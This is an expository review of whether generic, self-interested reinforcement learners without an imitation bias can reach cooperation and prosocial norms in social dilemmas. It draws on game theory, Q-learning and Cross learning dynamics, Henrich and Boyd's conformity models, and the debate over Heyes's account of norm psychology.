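# Can reinforcement learning without a built-in tendency to imitate produce cooperation and prosocial norms?

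## Social dilemmas, learning from reward, and the question about imitation

In a social dilemma, each individual gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Overfishing is a standard example, because each boat earns more by catching more, but if every boat does this, the fish run out. People do sometimes cooperate in these situations, and many theories explain this by supposing that they copy those who earn more, have prestige, or belong to the majority.

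Reinforcement learning is a different account of how behaviour changes. A learner tries actions, receives a reward after each, and comes to repeat the ones that brought higher rewards. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) contrast this introspective trial and error with imitation, which they describe as "looking outward". They also point out that models of imitation require players to see each other's strategies and payoffs, which is often unrealistic.

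Results about imitators do not settle whether reinforcement learners can cooperate without a built-in tendency to imitate. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that researchers have mostly studied the known routes to cooperation under natural selection or social learning. A route that works when successful strategies spread through a population may not work for an individual that learns only from its own experience.

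### Two games

In the donation game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, where b is larger than c. Defecting changes neither payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
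| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases because cooperating takes 1 from the player and doesn't change what it receives from the other. Two players who reason this way both defect and earn 0 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

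The donation game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game in this field. In their survey *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) separate two motives for defecting: greed, the extra payoff from cheating a cooperator, and fear, the loss from being cheated. With the numbers above, each is worth 1. The survey defines social dilemmas more broadly, to include games with only one of these motives.

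The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the laboratory version in *Neural traits characterize unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators, and noncooperators in group‐based cooperation*, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each token contributed therefore returns half a token to every player, including the one who gave it.

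If all four give everything, the pot of 80 becomes 160 and each player ends with 40. If one keeps all 20 tokens while the others give theirs, the pot of 60 becomes 120 and each player receives 30, so the three contributors end with 30 and the free-rider with 50. If nobody gives, everyone keeps 20. In general, with n players and a multiplier r, each token given returns r/n to its giver, and the game is a dilemma whenever r is above 1 and below n.

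In the four-player game, a contributor loses half a token on net, and the other three players together gain one and a half. This is the same three-to-one ratio of benefit to cost as in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. But in the four-player game the benefit goes to three people at once, which makes it harder to reward or punish any one of them by giving or withholding.

All of this assumes that the players meet once. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* notes that when the same group plays repeatedly, contributing now may draw larger contributions from the others later. This can change which choice earns a player more.

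In real dilemmas, people's actions also change their surroundings. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, represents this with a state, such as the positions of all the players and the number of fish left. Every player picks an action, and the state and the actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which each player sees only part of the state and can punish another player with a beam, but only from within range. Players in a Markov game usually have no single action called "cooperate". They move, turn and gather, and whether a series of these actions counts as cooperation depends on how it affects everyone's rewards. The repeated donation game is a very small Markov game whose state can be just the two players'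 previous actions.

### Learning from reward

Fatima and colleagues trace reinforcement learning to the psychologist Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat responses that brought reward and avoid those that brought punishment. A reinforcement learner does not have to know the other player's payoffs or strategy, or even the rules of the game.

Q-learning is the most common method in this literature. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After every step the learner corrects one entry:

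Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get; both are between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the error, which is the newly estimated value of the step minus its current value in the table.

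Suppose a learner plays the repeated donation game with learning rate α = 0.1 and discount factor γ = 0.9. Both players cooperated in the last round, and the learner's entry for defecting in that state is 5. The learner defects, the partner cooperates again, and the learner collects 3. The new state is "I defected, the other cooperated", where the best entry is 4, so the estimated value of the step is 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6. The error is 6.6 − 5 = 1.6, and the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation rises by 0.1 × 1.6, from 5 to 5.16.

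Now suppose the partner tends to respond to defection by defecting, so that the best entry for the new state falls from 4 to 1. The next time the learner defects after mutual cooperation, it still collects 3, but the step now appears to be worth only 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, so the entry for defecting falls from 5.16 to about 5.03. It falls because the table now reflects the lower rewards that follow defection, even though no one has told the learner that betrayal is wrong and its reward contains no term for the partner's welfare. This is the main way learning from reward could favour cooperation.

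The discount factor, γ, determines how much of a reward's value reaches earlier steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a corridor of three cells and a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the learner's first successful run gives a value of 1 to the last step only. The second run gives the step before it a value of 0.9, and the third gives the step before that 0.81. With γ = 0, only the last step ever acquires a value. With γ = 1, both directions look equally good from the middle cell, because the learner could always turn back and still reach the exit.

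In the donation game, cooperating means giving up 1 now. A future of mutual cooperation at 2 per round is worth 20 to a learner with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 4 to one with γ = 0.5, and 2 to one with γ = 0, which values only the current round. The discount factor is not specifically social, so it does not amount to a hidden tendency to cooperate. But the designer chooses it, so when patient learners cooperate, they have not learned their patience.

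A learner that always took the action with the highest entry might never find out that another was better, so it also has to explore. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any action at random. Boltzmann exploration chooses more evenly between actions when their estimated rewards are closer. Murphy compares the two for a pair of actions with estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 takes the weaker action 5 per cent of the time, and a Boltzmann learner at a temperature of 1 takes it 45 per cent of the time. In a social dilemma, unlike in solitary learning, one player's exploration also affects what the other learns. If two ε-greedy players with ε = 0.1 have both settled on cooperation, at least one of them still defects by accident in nearly one round out of ten, and both players learn from the result.

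Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the learner's policy, its probabilities of taking each action in each state, instead of using a table of values. In the basic version, REINFORCE, the learner plays through an episode and adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action. It then makes actions followed by a high total more likely and those followed by a low total less likely. High and low are usually relative to a baseline, such as the average return from that state. Actor–critic methods learn that baseline alongside the policy. These methods still follow Thorndike's logic and share its weakness, since an action may gain credit for a good result that it did nothing to bring about.

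Both families of methods began with one learner in an environment with fixed rules, where there are guarantees about what it will learn. For example, tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. The most direct way to use these methods with several learners is independent learning, in which each learner treats the others as part of its environment. The guarantees then no longer hold, because the other learners change their behavior as they learn.

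An independent learner's updates do not account for how its own actions change its partner's later behaviour. If the partner cooperates in 80 per cent of rounds, whatever the learner does, defecting earns 2.4 on average and cooperating earns 1.4. If the partner later learns from its own rewards to cooperate in only 20 per cent of rounds, defecting earns 0.6 and cooperating earns −0.4. The learner is worse off by 1.8 whichever action it takes, but the advantage of defecting is still 1. Even if the learner's own defections taught the partner to defect, its update treats the change as unrelated to its actions. This is one reason independent learners so often end up defecting against each other.

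We use two terms to distinguish what such a system learned from what its designer supplied. A self-interested learner is rewarded only for its own payoff, with no term for the payoffs or approval of others. A generic learner has a learning rule and reward that contain nothing designed for social life. In particular, it has no imitation bias, which is a built-in tendency to adopt others' behaviour whether or not its own rewards have favoured doing so.

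### Norms, and three questions in one

People seldom decide whether to cooperate by private calculation alone, because others watch and object to what they do. A social norm is a group's shared pattern of approving some behaviour and sanctioning other behaviour, where a sanction is a reward or punishment that one individual gives another for what it did. Vinitsky and colleagues use the example of car horns, where a driver has an opportunity to sanction whenever another driver is within earshot. Honking expresses disapproval, and they count not honking as approval. A norm exists only when drivers broadly agree on which manoeuvres earn a honk, so that the group as a whole classifies driving as acceptable or unacceptable.

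Research on reputation uses the word "norm" more narrowly. Geng and colleagues use "social norm" to mean the rule that determines whether a player's act earns it a good or bad reputation. Players with a bad reputation are punished by how later partners treat them.

Neither definition requires a norm to be beneficial, and groups have enforced discriminatory norms and pointless ones. But a norm against defection can sustain cooperation where the payoffs of a dilemma alone would not. Defecting in the donation game leaves a player 1 better off, so a punishment that reliably lowers the defector's payoff by more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice even for a wholly selfish player. Someone has to do the punishing, though, and if it lowers the punisher's own payoff, each player would rather leave it to the others, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

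So "can reward learning produce cooperation?" is really several questions, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether cooperation is stable, meaning whether learners who already cooperate will keep doing so given their rewards. Geng and colleagues test this by checking whether each action in the cooperative pattern earns its player strictly more, over the discounted future, than any alternative. Cooperation fails this test in a single round of the donation game, as the table of payoffs shows, but can pass it with repetition, reputation or a changing environment.

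A proof that cooperation is stable doesn't show that learners who start out selfish will reach it. In one version of the stag hunt, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when only one player cooperates, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 2. This is not a social dilemma in the strict sense, because a player facing a cooperator earns more by cooperating, which makes mutual cooperation stable. Mutual defection is also stable, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Two learners who begin by defecting can therefore keep defecting indefinitely, even though each would earn four times as much if both cooperated. Much of the optimism about selfish learners rests on proofs of stability, so the starting point of each experiment is worth checking.

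The hardest question is whether learners can create the norm that supports cooperation. When others already punish defectors, ordinary learning from reward is enough to teach a learner to obey, because obeying avoids punishment. To create a norm, a group without one has to begin punishing, even though punishing reduces the punishers' own reward, and has to converge on the same targets. Vinitsky and colleagues did see norms emerge among their learners, which learned the content of those norms. But the researchers had built in the inclination to have norms, by giving each learner a module for predicting what the group disapproves of and a motivation to punish accordingly.

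## What an imitation bias is, and when a learner has none

An imitation bias, the built-in tendency to copy that a generic learner lacks, can take several forms, which differ in whom the individual copies.

### Whom to copy

Payoff-biased imitation means copying those who earn more. Modellers often write it as the Fermi rule, in which a player compares its payoff with that of one other player, picked at random, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

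P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The number k sets how much the difference in payoffs affects whether the player copies. At k = 0, the player copies half the time regardless of payoffs. When k is very large, the player almost always copies someone who earns more and almost never copies someone who earns less.

If half of a large population cooperates in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and random partners, cooperators earn 0.5 on average and defectors earn 1.5. With k = 2, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.88, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.12, so defection spreads. The same would happen if 90 per cent cooperated, because the averages would be 1.7 and 2.7, and the gap would still be 1. Copying the successful therefore doesn't produce cooperation by itself, at least when partners are random.

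Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt what most of the group does. Someone who copies one random person has an 80 per cent chance of picking up a behaviour that 80 per cent of the group shows, so on average the behaviour's share stays the same. A conformist's chance is higher than 80 per cent, so common behaviours become more common regardless of how much reward they bring.

Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people who have high status or who get attention from others. It may not need a special mechanism. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that chimpanzees and children under about five may copy prestigious individuals simply because they notice them more, since such individuals are often bigger and louder and others are already looking at them. She thinks some adults deliberately learn from prestigious people, a policy they have picked up from their culture.

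Children also copy more than they need to. If an adult taps a puzzle box with a stick before opening it, many children tap it too, even when the tapping plainly does nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Children may do it because they have a built-in drive to copy, or because adults have often rewarded them for copying.

### The argument that cooperation needs biased copying

Henrich and Boyd (2001) make the argument carefully in *Why People Punish Defectors*, starting from the fact that people cooperate in large groups of non-relatives. Kinship cannot explain this, and in their reading of the models, repaying favours no longer sustains cooperation in groups larger than about ten.

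Punishment doesn't fill the gap, because it creates a second-order free-rider problem. Punishing others reduces the punisher's own reward, so a cooperator does better by leaving it to someone else. Punishing the non-punishers only moves the problem up a level, because whoever does that also loses reward.

Henrich and Boyd's main step is to notice how small the saving becomes once nearly everyone cooperates. They describe the change in a behaviour's share p of the population by

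change in p = p(1 − p) × [ (1 − w)D + w(2p − 1) ]

Here w is the strength of conformity relative to payoff-biased imitation. D is the behaviour's payoff advantage divided by the largest payoff difference possible in the game, so it lies between −1 and 1. The conformist term, w(2p − 1), is positive when more than half the group shows the behaviour and negative when fewer do.

Without punishment, cooperators always earn less by the full cost of cooperating, so D = −1. When almost everyone cooperates, p is close to 1 and the bracket comes to 2w − 1, which is positive only if w is above one half. Henrich and Boyd consider such strong conformity very unlikely, because no useful innovation could spread through a population that conformist.

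Punishment can persist with very little conformity. Suppose a group of 20 all cooperate and punish, but each member defects by mistake one time in a hundred. Cooperating lowers a member's payoff by 10. Each act of punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the defector's by 3. A mistaken defection happens about once every five rounds, so a punisher loses about 0.2 per round. The largest possible difference in payoff is about 60, the loss from being punished by everyone. D is then about −0.003, and conformity of a third of one per cent is enough to keep punishment common. This threshold is low partly because harsh punishment makes the divisor large, but dividing by the 10 lost by cooperating would still give only about 2 per cent.

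Each further level of punishment reduces the conformity required, by a factor of five in this example, because people have to punish at that level only after one more mistake. So any conformity, however weak, will stabilise punishment at some level. At every level below that, people who fail to punish are themselves punished, so payoffs alone favour punishing. If the total punishment for defecting exceeds the cost of cooperating, payoffs favour cooperation too.

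All this assumes that cooperators and punishers are already common. A group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable, and conformity helps to keep it that way. Henrich and Boyd therefore add competition between groups. Cooperative groups produce more, so they may grow faster or win wars. Their members also earn more, so people in neighbouring groups who copy successful people will tend to copy them. Henrich and Boyd suggest that genes that make people less likely to fail to cooperate or punish could then spread, since such failures now bring punishment.

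The argument shows that weak conformity would be enough to sustain punishment, but not that conformity is necessary. In the example, conformity has to offset a loss of 0.2 per round, and anything else that offset this small loss would also work. The argument also relies on competition between groups to select good norms over bad ones. A single group of reward learners has no such competition, so it would have to find the better outcome some other way.

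### Do people inherit a psychology made for norms?

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, treat the psychology of cultural learning, including these biases, as a likely product of natural selection. Conformity can be useful well beyond cooperation, because it lets people learn what to eat or how to hunt without having to find out for themselves.

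Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, propose that people inherit two more specialised mechanisms for learning and following norms. They define a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do, which holds whether or not any law or institution backs it. People are motivated to follow norms as ends in themselves. In their model, an innate acquisition mechanism detects signs of a norm in the surrounding group and infers its content. An innate implementation mechanism stores the norm, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish violators.

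Sripada and Stich point out that every known society has norms, although their content varies enormously. The Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America prize displays of fighting bravado. Children can tell norms from other social rules by the age of three to five, and they get angry at violators without anyone teaching them to. Adults tip in restaurants they'll never visit again, and in anonymous experiments they pay to punish free-riders. Sripada and Stich find it hard to see what could explain all this except innate mechanisms.

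An inherited norm psychology differs from an imitation bias. Someone with Sripada and Stich's mechanisms could learn from reprimands that the group forbids something most of its members do in secret, and then refrain from it, whereas a conformist would copy the majority. Vinitsky and colleagues' learners, which have a module for predicting disapproval, are closer to Sripada and Stich's model than to Henrich and Boyd's.

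Heyes disputes that the evidence points to innate mechanisms. Societies that face similar problems could all have arrived at norms using the same general abilities. Reading is important in many societies, yet it is too recent for anyone to have evolved a mechanism for it. Early development suggests innateness only if children have had no chance to learn, but adults constantly reveal their attitudes to how others behave. In field studies, costly punishment of strangers is infrequent when no one is watching.

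Heyes replaces the innate mechanisms with what she calls a "cognitive gadget", a specialised way of thinking that children acquire from other people. Before they have it, they rely on general processes that many animals share. A toddler who hands over a toy gets a hug and becomes more likely to do it again. The act can later become rewarding in itself, because the child has so often felt itself doing it just before a reward. Heyes's example is a Victorian child who learned to stand up when an adult entered the room, at first for smiles and attention, and eventually enjoyed standing up for its own sake. If this is right, ordinary reinforcement can lead people to follow a norm as an end in itself.

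On her account, early enforcement doesn't require any idea of a rule either. People and animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so a child is friendlier to people who act in the usual way, which rewards them without the child intending it. Children also discover that words like "No!" and "Stop!" change what others do. They learn to reason explicitly about what one ought to do only later, through conversation with parents and peers. Culture seems to affect the timing. By the age of three, children in China favour people they have seen helping others, while children in Germany do so by five.

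Heyes presents this as a framework to test, and much of it hasn't been tested yet. The infants she describes also have advantages over a bare reward learner. They inherit a tendency to attend to faces and voices and a heightened sensitivity to social rewards, and they grow up among adults who already reward and punish. Her account explains how a child comes to follow and enforce existing norms, but not how a group without norms gets its first one.

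### The replies to Heyes

Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, doubts that such simple processes can explain the emotional pull of a norm. He imagines talking to a colleague who is about to lose their job and doesn't know it. Keeping quiet would be easier, and he explicitly reasons that he should, but the pressure to speak builds until he has to. Birch argues that model-free reinforcement learning, which stores values for actions without predicting their consequences, can't explain this, because he expects only discomfort from speaking.

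This part of the objection isn't decisive. A model-free learner acts on past rewards, so years of approval for honesty could produce some of the pull towards it even when being honest is about to hurt. Birch's comparison with skills is harder to answer. A good tennis player can choose to play badly against a child, but people often can't stop feeling the pull of a norm even when they intend to break it. Heyes replies in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2023) that in such cases she feels only a general sense of conflict, like hesitating between two supermarket queues, and that experiments would be needed to find out which experience is typical.

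Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, worry that Heyes's criteria for norms are too easy to meet. Female fruit flies that watch other females mate come to prefer males of the same colour, which produces local traditions that might then count as norms. Heyes answers that norms require both compliance and enforcement. Vervet monkeys joining a new group would qualify if they adopted its food preferences because its members rewarded those preferences or punished different ones. Flies that only copy would not qualify, though they show that copying can create a shared tradition without sanctions. Monsó and Moore also ask how people came to say "your behaviour is inappropriate" instead of "I don't like your behaviour", and Heyes accepts that she needs to say much more about language.

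Other researchers look for a position in between. In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) combines goal-directed reinforcement learning, in which an individual chooses actions by their expected outcomes, with shared intentionality, the capacity to form goals and intentions jointly with others. He argues that means-end reasoning and shared intentionality evolved in response to each other and together made social norms possible. Heyes objects that researchers who favour shared intentionality tend to collect evidence that fits it without testing it against simpler accounts. She grants that their studies often control for how familiar an action is, but says they seldom do so to decide between two theories.

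Vogel and Lockwood pointed out that the same learning algorithm can serve social and non-social learning while running in partly different brain areas. Heyes agreed and said that her claim about "general" learning is about the algorithm. The same standard suits artificial learners, because whether one is generic depends on its learning rule and reward, not on the hardware or network it runs on.

### What each rule needs to know

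The rules also differ in the information they require.

| Rule | What the individual has to observe |
|---|---|
| Payoff-biased imitation | Another's strategy and payoff, and its own payoff |
| Conformist bias | How many others do each thing |
| Prestige bias | Whom others attend to, and what that person does |
| Learning from reward | Its own actions and rewards, and whatever else the designer puts into the state |

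Payoff-biased imitation is the most demanding of these rules because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, payoffs are often hidden. Strategies are also hard to see. A player who has cooperated three times in a row may be an unconditional cooperator or only repaying a cooperative partner, and an imitator can't tell which until somebody defects.

An imitator can take up a behaviour it has never tried, whereas a reward learner has to try the behaviour and bear the consequences. This is a handicap for the reward learner in a social dilemma, because the first learner to cooperate among defectors is worse off for doing so.

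### Why reinforcement can look like imitation

Despite these differences, simple reinforcement and payoff-biased imitation can follow the same equation on average. Cross learning, an early and very simple form of reinforcement learning, shows why. A Cross learner in the donation game keeps only its probability x of cooperating. If it cooperates and receives reward r, it raises x by α × r × (1 − x), where α is the learning rate. If it defects and receives r, it lowers x by α × r × x. Rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, so we add 1 to each payoff in the donation game and divide the result by 4.

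Suppose x = 0.6, α = 0.1, and the partner cooperates half the time. Cooperating now earns 0.375 on average and defecting 0.625. When the learner cooperates, x rises by 0.015 on average, and when it defects, x falls by 0.0375. It cooperates 60 per cent of the time, so the expected change is 0.6 × 0.015 − 0.4 × 0.0375 = −0.006. Cooperating does get reinforced every time it earns something, but defecting gets reinforced more. In general,

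expected change in x = α × x(1 − x) × (average reward for cooperating − average reward for defecting)

Apart from the factor α, the right-hand side is the replicator equation for two strategies. That equation describes a population in which each strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. With k/2 in place of α, it also describes imitators who use the Fermi rule, as long as payoff differences are small. Among imitators, the factor x(1 − x) reflects how often a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, whereas in the learner it arises because the more often an action is tried, the less room there is to raise its probability.

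Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that, for two players, the path of Cross learning converges to the path given by the replicator equation as the learning rate goes to zero (as stated in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, 2025). *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) finds a similar correspondence for a learner that discounts its past payoffs, and calls the matching rule "imitation of exponentially-discounted success". The name refers to a population of imitators that would follow the same equation, but the learner itself doesn't imitate anyone.

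Payoff-biased imitation and reward learning both lead to defection in a one-shot dilemma where everyone meets everyone. This result is evidence against the idea that this kind of imitation promotes cooperation in a way that reward learning doesn't.

The likeness is exact only for vanishingly small steps. A real learner takes larger ones, so chance affects how it learns. A Cross learner also stops changing once its probability of cooperating reaches 0 or 1, as *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes, whereas a population of imitators can keep every strategy that somebody still uses. Exploration changes the equation too. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a learner that keeps exploring corresponds to a replicator equation with mutation. Leonardos and Piliouras showed that exploration can change which outcomes are stable,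 according to the history given in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026).

According to the same history, most of these results concern one-shot games, in which actions don't change the situation that players face next. The simple replicator equation therefore can't represent a Q-learner discovering that defecting now can make others less likely to cooperate later. Cross learning also has nothing like Henrich and Boyd's conformist term, which favours the majority's behaviour regardless of its payoff. Of the biases described above, conformity therefore most clearly adds something to learning from reward.

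### Three grades of generic learner

Researchers apply labels like "generic" and "self-interested" to learners that differ a good deal, and it helps to give the main types names.

An own-reward learner, such as a Cross learner, sees only its own actions and rewards. If a group of such learners comes to cooperate, copying can't be the reason, because none of them can see what the others do.

An observing learner also sees what others do, and sometimes what they earn, but its reward is only its own payoff. One example is the Q-learner that remembers both players' last actions in the donation game. It can learn to return cooperation and punish defection, which an own-reward learner can't do directly.

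A socially motivated learner gets an extra reward, such as a bonus for acting like others or for being fair. This bonus is a pseudoreward, meaning that the designer builds it into the learner and it isn't part of the game's payoffs. Even if its update rule is ordinary, this learner isn't generic under the strict definition, and if it cooperates, the added bonus is part of the explanation.

Observation alone doesn't amount to an imitation bias. A designer has to add one, as Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) do in two ways in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*. In one method, the learner follows its own policy part of the time and otherwise moves towards an expert. In the other, it adds a bonus to its stored value for any action it sees the expert take. If the stored value for turning left is 2 and the bonus is 1, watching the expert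 turn left raises the value to 3, although the learner has received no reward.

An agent can learn to copy because copying is rewarded, without having an imitation bias. Suppose one of two trees bears fruit each day, and a companion knows which. A learner that sees the companion go left or right will soon learn to go the same way. Changing the rewards would show that it has no built-in bias. If both trees bore fruit, but each had enough for only one eater and the companion always got to its tree first, the learner would come to choose the other tree, whereas a built-in bias would keep pulling it after the companion.

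Heyes proposes much the same test for children. If they copy adults because copying has brought rewards, they should readily learn, when rewarded for it, to copy young children, members of other groups, or people who seem to have moved an object carelessly. If they have an inherited drive to act like their group, they should find this difficult or impossible to learn.

An experimenter can still mistake learned copying for a built-in tendency. A neural network trained for a long time where copying increases its reward may keep copying when it enters a social dilemma where copying doesn't. The experimenter then has to count the earlier training as part of what the designer supplied. It can also be unclear whether copying is built in when the designer includes "copy a neighbour" among the available actions. This gives the learner the ability to copy, but whether it does so depends on the rewards.

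An agent rewarded for agreeing with its group is a different case. Let it play the donation game with a cooperation cost of 1 and receive a bonus of m times the share of the group that acts as it does. If a share p cooperates, cooperating brings a bonus of mp and defecting brings m(1 − p), so the total advantage of cooperating is

−1 + m(2p − 1)

The second term has the same form as the conformist term in Henrich and Boyd's equation. With m = 2, cooperating is better when more than 75 per cent of the group cooperates, and defecting is better below that. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement, but its designer has moved the conformist bias from the learning rule into the reward. Vinitsky and colleagues motivated their learners to punish what their group disapproves of, and those learners are socially motivated for the same reason.

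If other players reward agreement, say by sharing food with those who act as they do, that reward is part of the game, and a self-interested learner can learn to conform. If agreeing feels good in itself, the reward comes from within the learner, who either inherited it or acquired it through earlier learning. Heyes cites brain studies in which hearing that others share one's opinion activates the reward system, as food or money does. This supports her view that one general mechanism handles all these rewards, but it doesn't show whether the reward from agreement is inherited or learned, because either could activate the same system.

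## Why self-interested learners often end in mutual defection

A learner without an imitation bias learns only from its own rewards, and in a social dilemma those rewards often lead it to defect. This happens for four separate reasons. Real cases usually combine them, but small examples can show each one separately.

### Defection pays more in every round

The simplest Q-learner has no memory of earlier rounds, so its table has one entry for cooperating and one for defecting. If it counts only the current reward and plays the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the entry for defecting ends up 1 higher than the entry for cooperating. This holds however often the partner cooperates, so the learner comes to defect.

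A partner who punishes defection can't easily stop a self-interested learner from defecting, because the punishment arrives one round late and the learner attributes it to whatever it is doing in that round.

In an early study, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) had Q-learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners without memory always ended up defecting, according to Waltman and Kaymak (2006) in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*.

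### A lone cooperator earns less

Two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation, but only if they switched together. If both explore with ε = 0.1, each cooperates by accident in 5 per cent of rounds, and both cooperate in only one round in 400. In the donation game, a learner that cooperates by accident therefore faces a defector 19 times out of 20 and earns −1 each time. Cooperating earns −0.85 on average and defecting earns 0.15, so each learner mostly learns from exploration that defecting is better.

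Memory doesn't remove this obstacle. A learner that remembers the last round could discover that mutual cooperation tends to continue, but only after experiencing some. If both players normally defect regardless of what happened before, the chance that they both cooperate by accident in three given consecutive rounds is one in 64 million.

With favourable payoffs, one round of accidental mutual cooperation can be enough to make self-interested learners cooperate deliberately. In *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game* (Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues, 2017), memoryless Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.25 earned 4.1 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone cooperator earned 0 and the defector earned 5. After a long spell of defection, a learner's estimated value for cooperating is close to 0. One accidental round of mutual cooperation raises it to 0.25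 × 4.1 = 1.025, just above the 1 the learner has been earning by defecting, so both players then choose to cooperate.

These spells of cooperation lasted 73 games on average, until accidental defections made defecting look better again. Both players cooperated in 11 per cent of the 100,000 games and both defected in 83 per cent. If mutual cooperation had paid 4 or less, a single game in which both players cooperated by accident could not have started a spell.

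Waltman and Kaymak proved that memoryless learners can even settle on cooperation permanently. They assumed a learning rate of 1, so that each entry is simply the last reward for that action, and Boltzmann exploration with a temperature close to zero. The learners converge to mutual cooperation if

(mutual cooperation − mutual defection) > 2 × (mutual defection − lone cooperation)

where each term is the payoff to one player. They converge to mutual defection if the inequality points the other way. Under Boltzmann exploration, an accident becomes less likely as the gap between the two entries grows. One accident is enough to end mutual cooperation, and the gap on the left makes that accident unlikely. Ending mutual defection takes two accidents at once, which is why the gap on the right counts twice. In the donation game the condition becomes b > 3c, so the game with b = 3 and c = 1 lies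 exactly on the boundary.

Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* extends this kind of result to a wide class of algorithms based on Q-values. Learning always converges to one of two states, and the learning rate and payoffs determine whether players cooperate or defect.

This cooperation depends on outdated estimates. When two of Waltman and Kaymak's learners cooperate, each one's estimate of the value of defecting was last updated when its partner was also defecting. If that estimate reflected the current reward for defecting against a cooperator, the learner would defect.

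### The harm from defecting comes late

In the donation game, a player who cooperates loses payoff in the same round, so rewards are easy to connect to actions. The connection is harder to learn in overfishing, because a crew that takes too much earns more today and the catch shrinks later.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple game in which the delay is easy to calculate. Ten players share a stock that can grow to 40. When it is full, a restrained player takes 2 and a greedy one takes 4. If everyone is restrained, 20 remains and grows back to 40. If one player is greedy, 18 remains and grows back to only 37.8, so a restrained player takes only 1.89 in the next round instead of 2. The stock then takes several more rounds to recover fully.

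The greedy player gains 2 immediately but loses about 0.23 over the following rounds. The other nine also lose about 0.23 each, or a little over 2 in total. If all ten are greedy in the same round, nothing remains, so nobody earns anything again.

Most of the harm from overharvesting falls on others, and a self-interested learner has no reason to avoid that part. Its own share is also hard to learn about, because the gain of 2 comes immediately while the loss is spread over several later rounds. If the other nine each overharvest by accident in 5 per cent of rounds, at least one of them does so in 37 per cent of rounds, and the learner's harvest then falls even though it did nothing to cause this. Learning is easier if the learner can see the stock, because it can then learn directly what a smaller stock is worth.

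An agent can learn restraint even when the harm from overharvesting is delayed. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and an empty patch never recovers within the episode. An agent playing alone with a discount factor of 0.99 learned to harvest sustainably. It bore all the harm from its own overharvesting, and no other agents' actions complicated its learning.

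### The partner keeps learning

Independent learners treat the partner as part of the environment, which works well when the partner's strategy is fixed. All of Sandholm and Crites's Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. In the donation game with γ = 0.9, always cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 20, while always defecting against it is worth 3.

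The same learners had much more trouble learning to cooperate with each other. Those that did best saw a longer history, used a lookup table instead of a recurrent neural network (a network with its own internal memory), and explored for longer. They had learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but now neither partner began with a strategy that rewarded cooperation.

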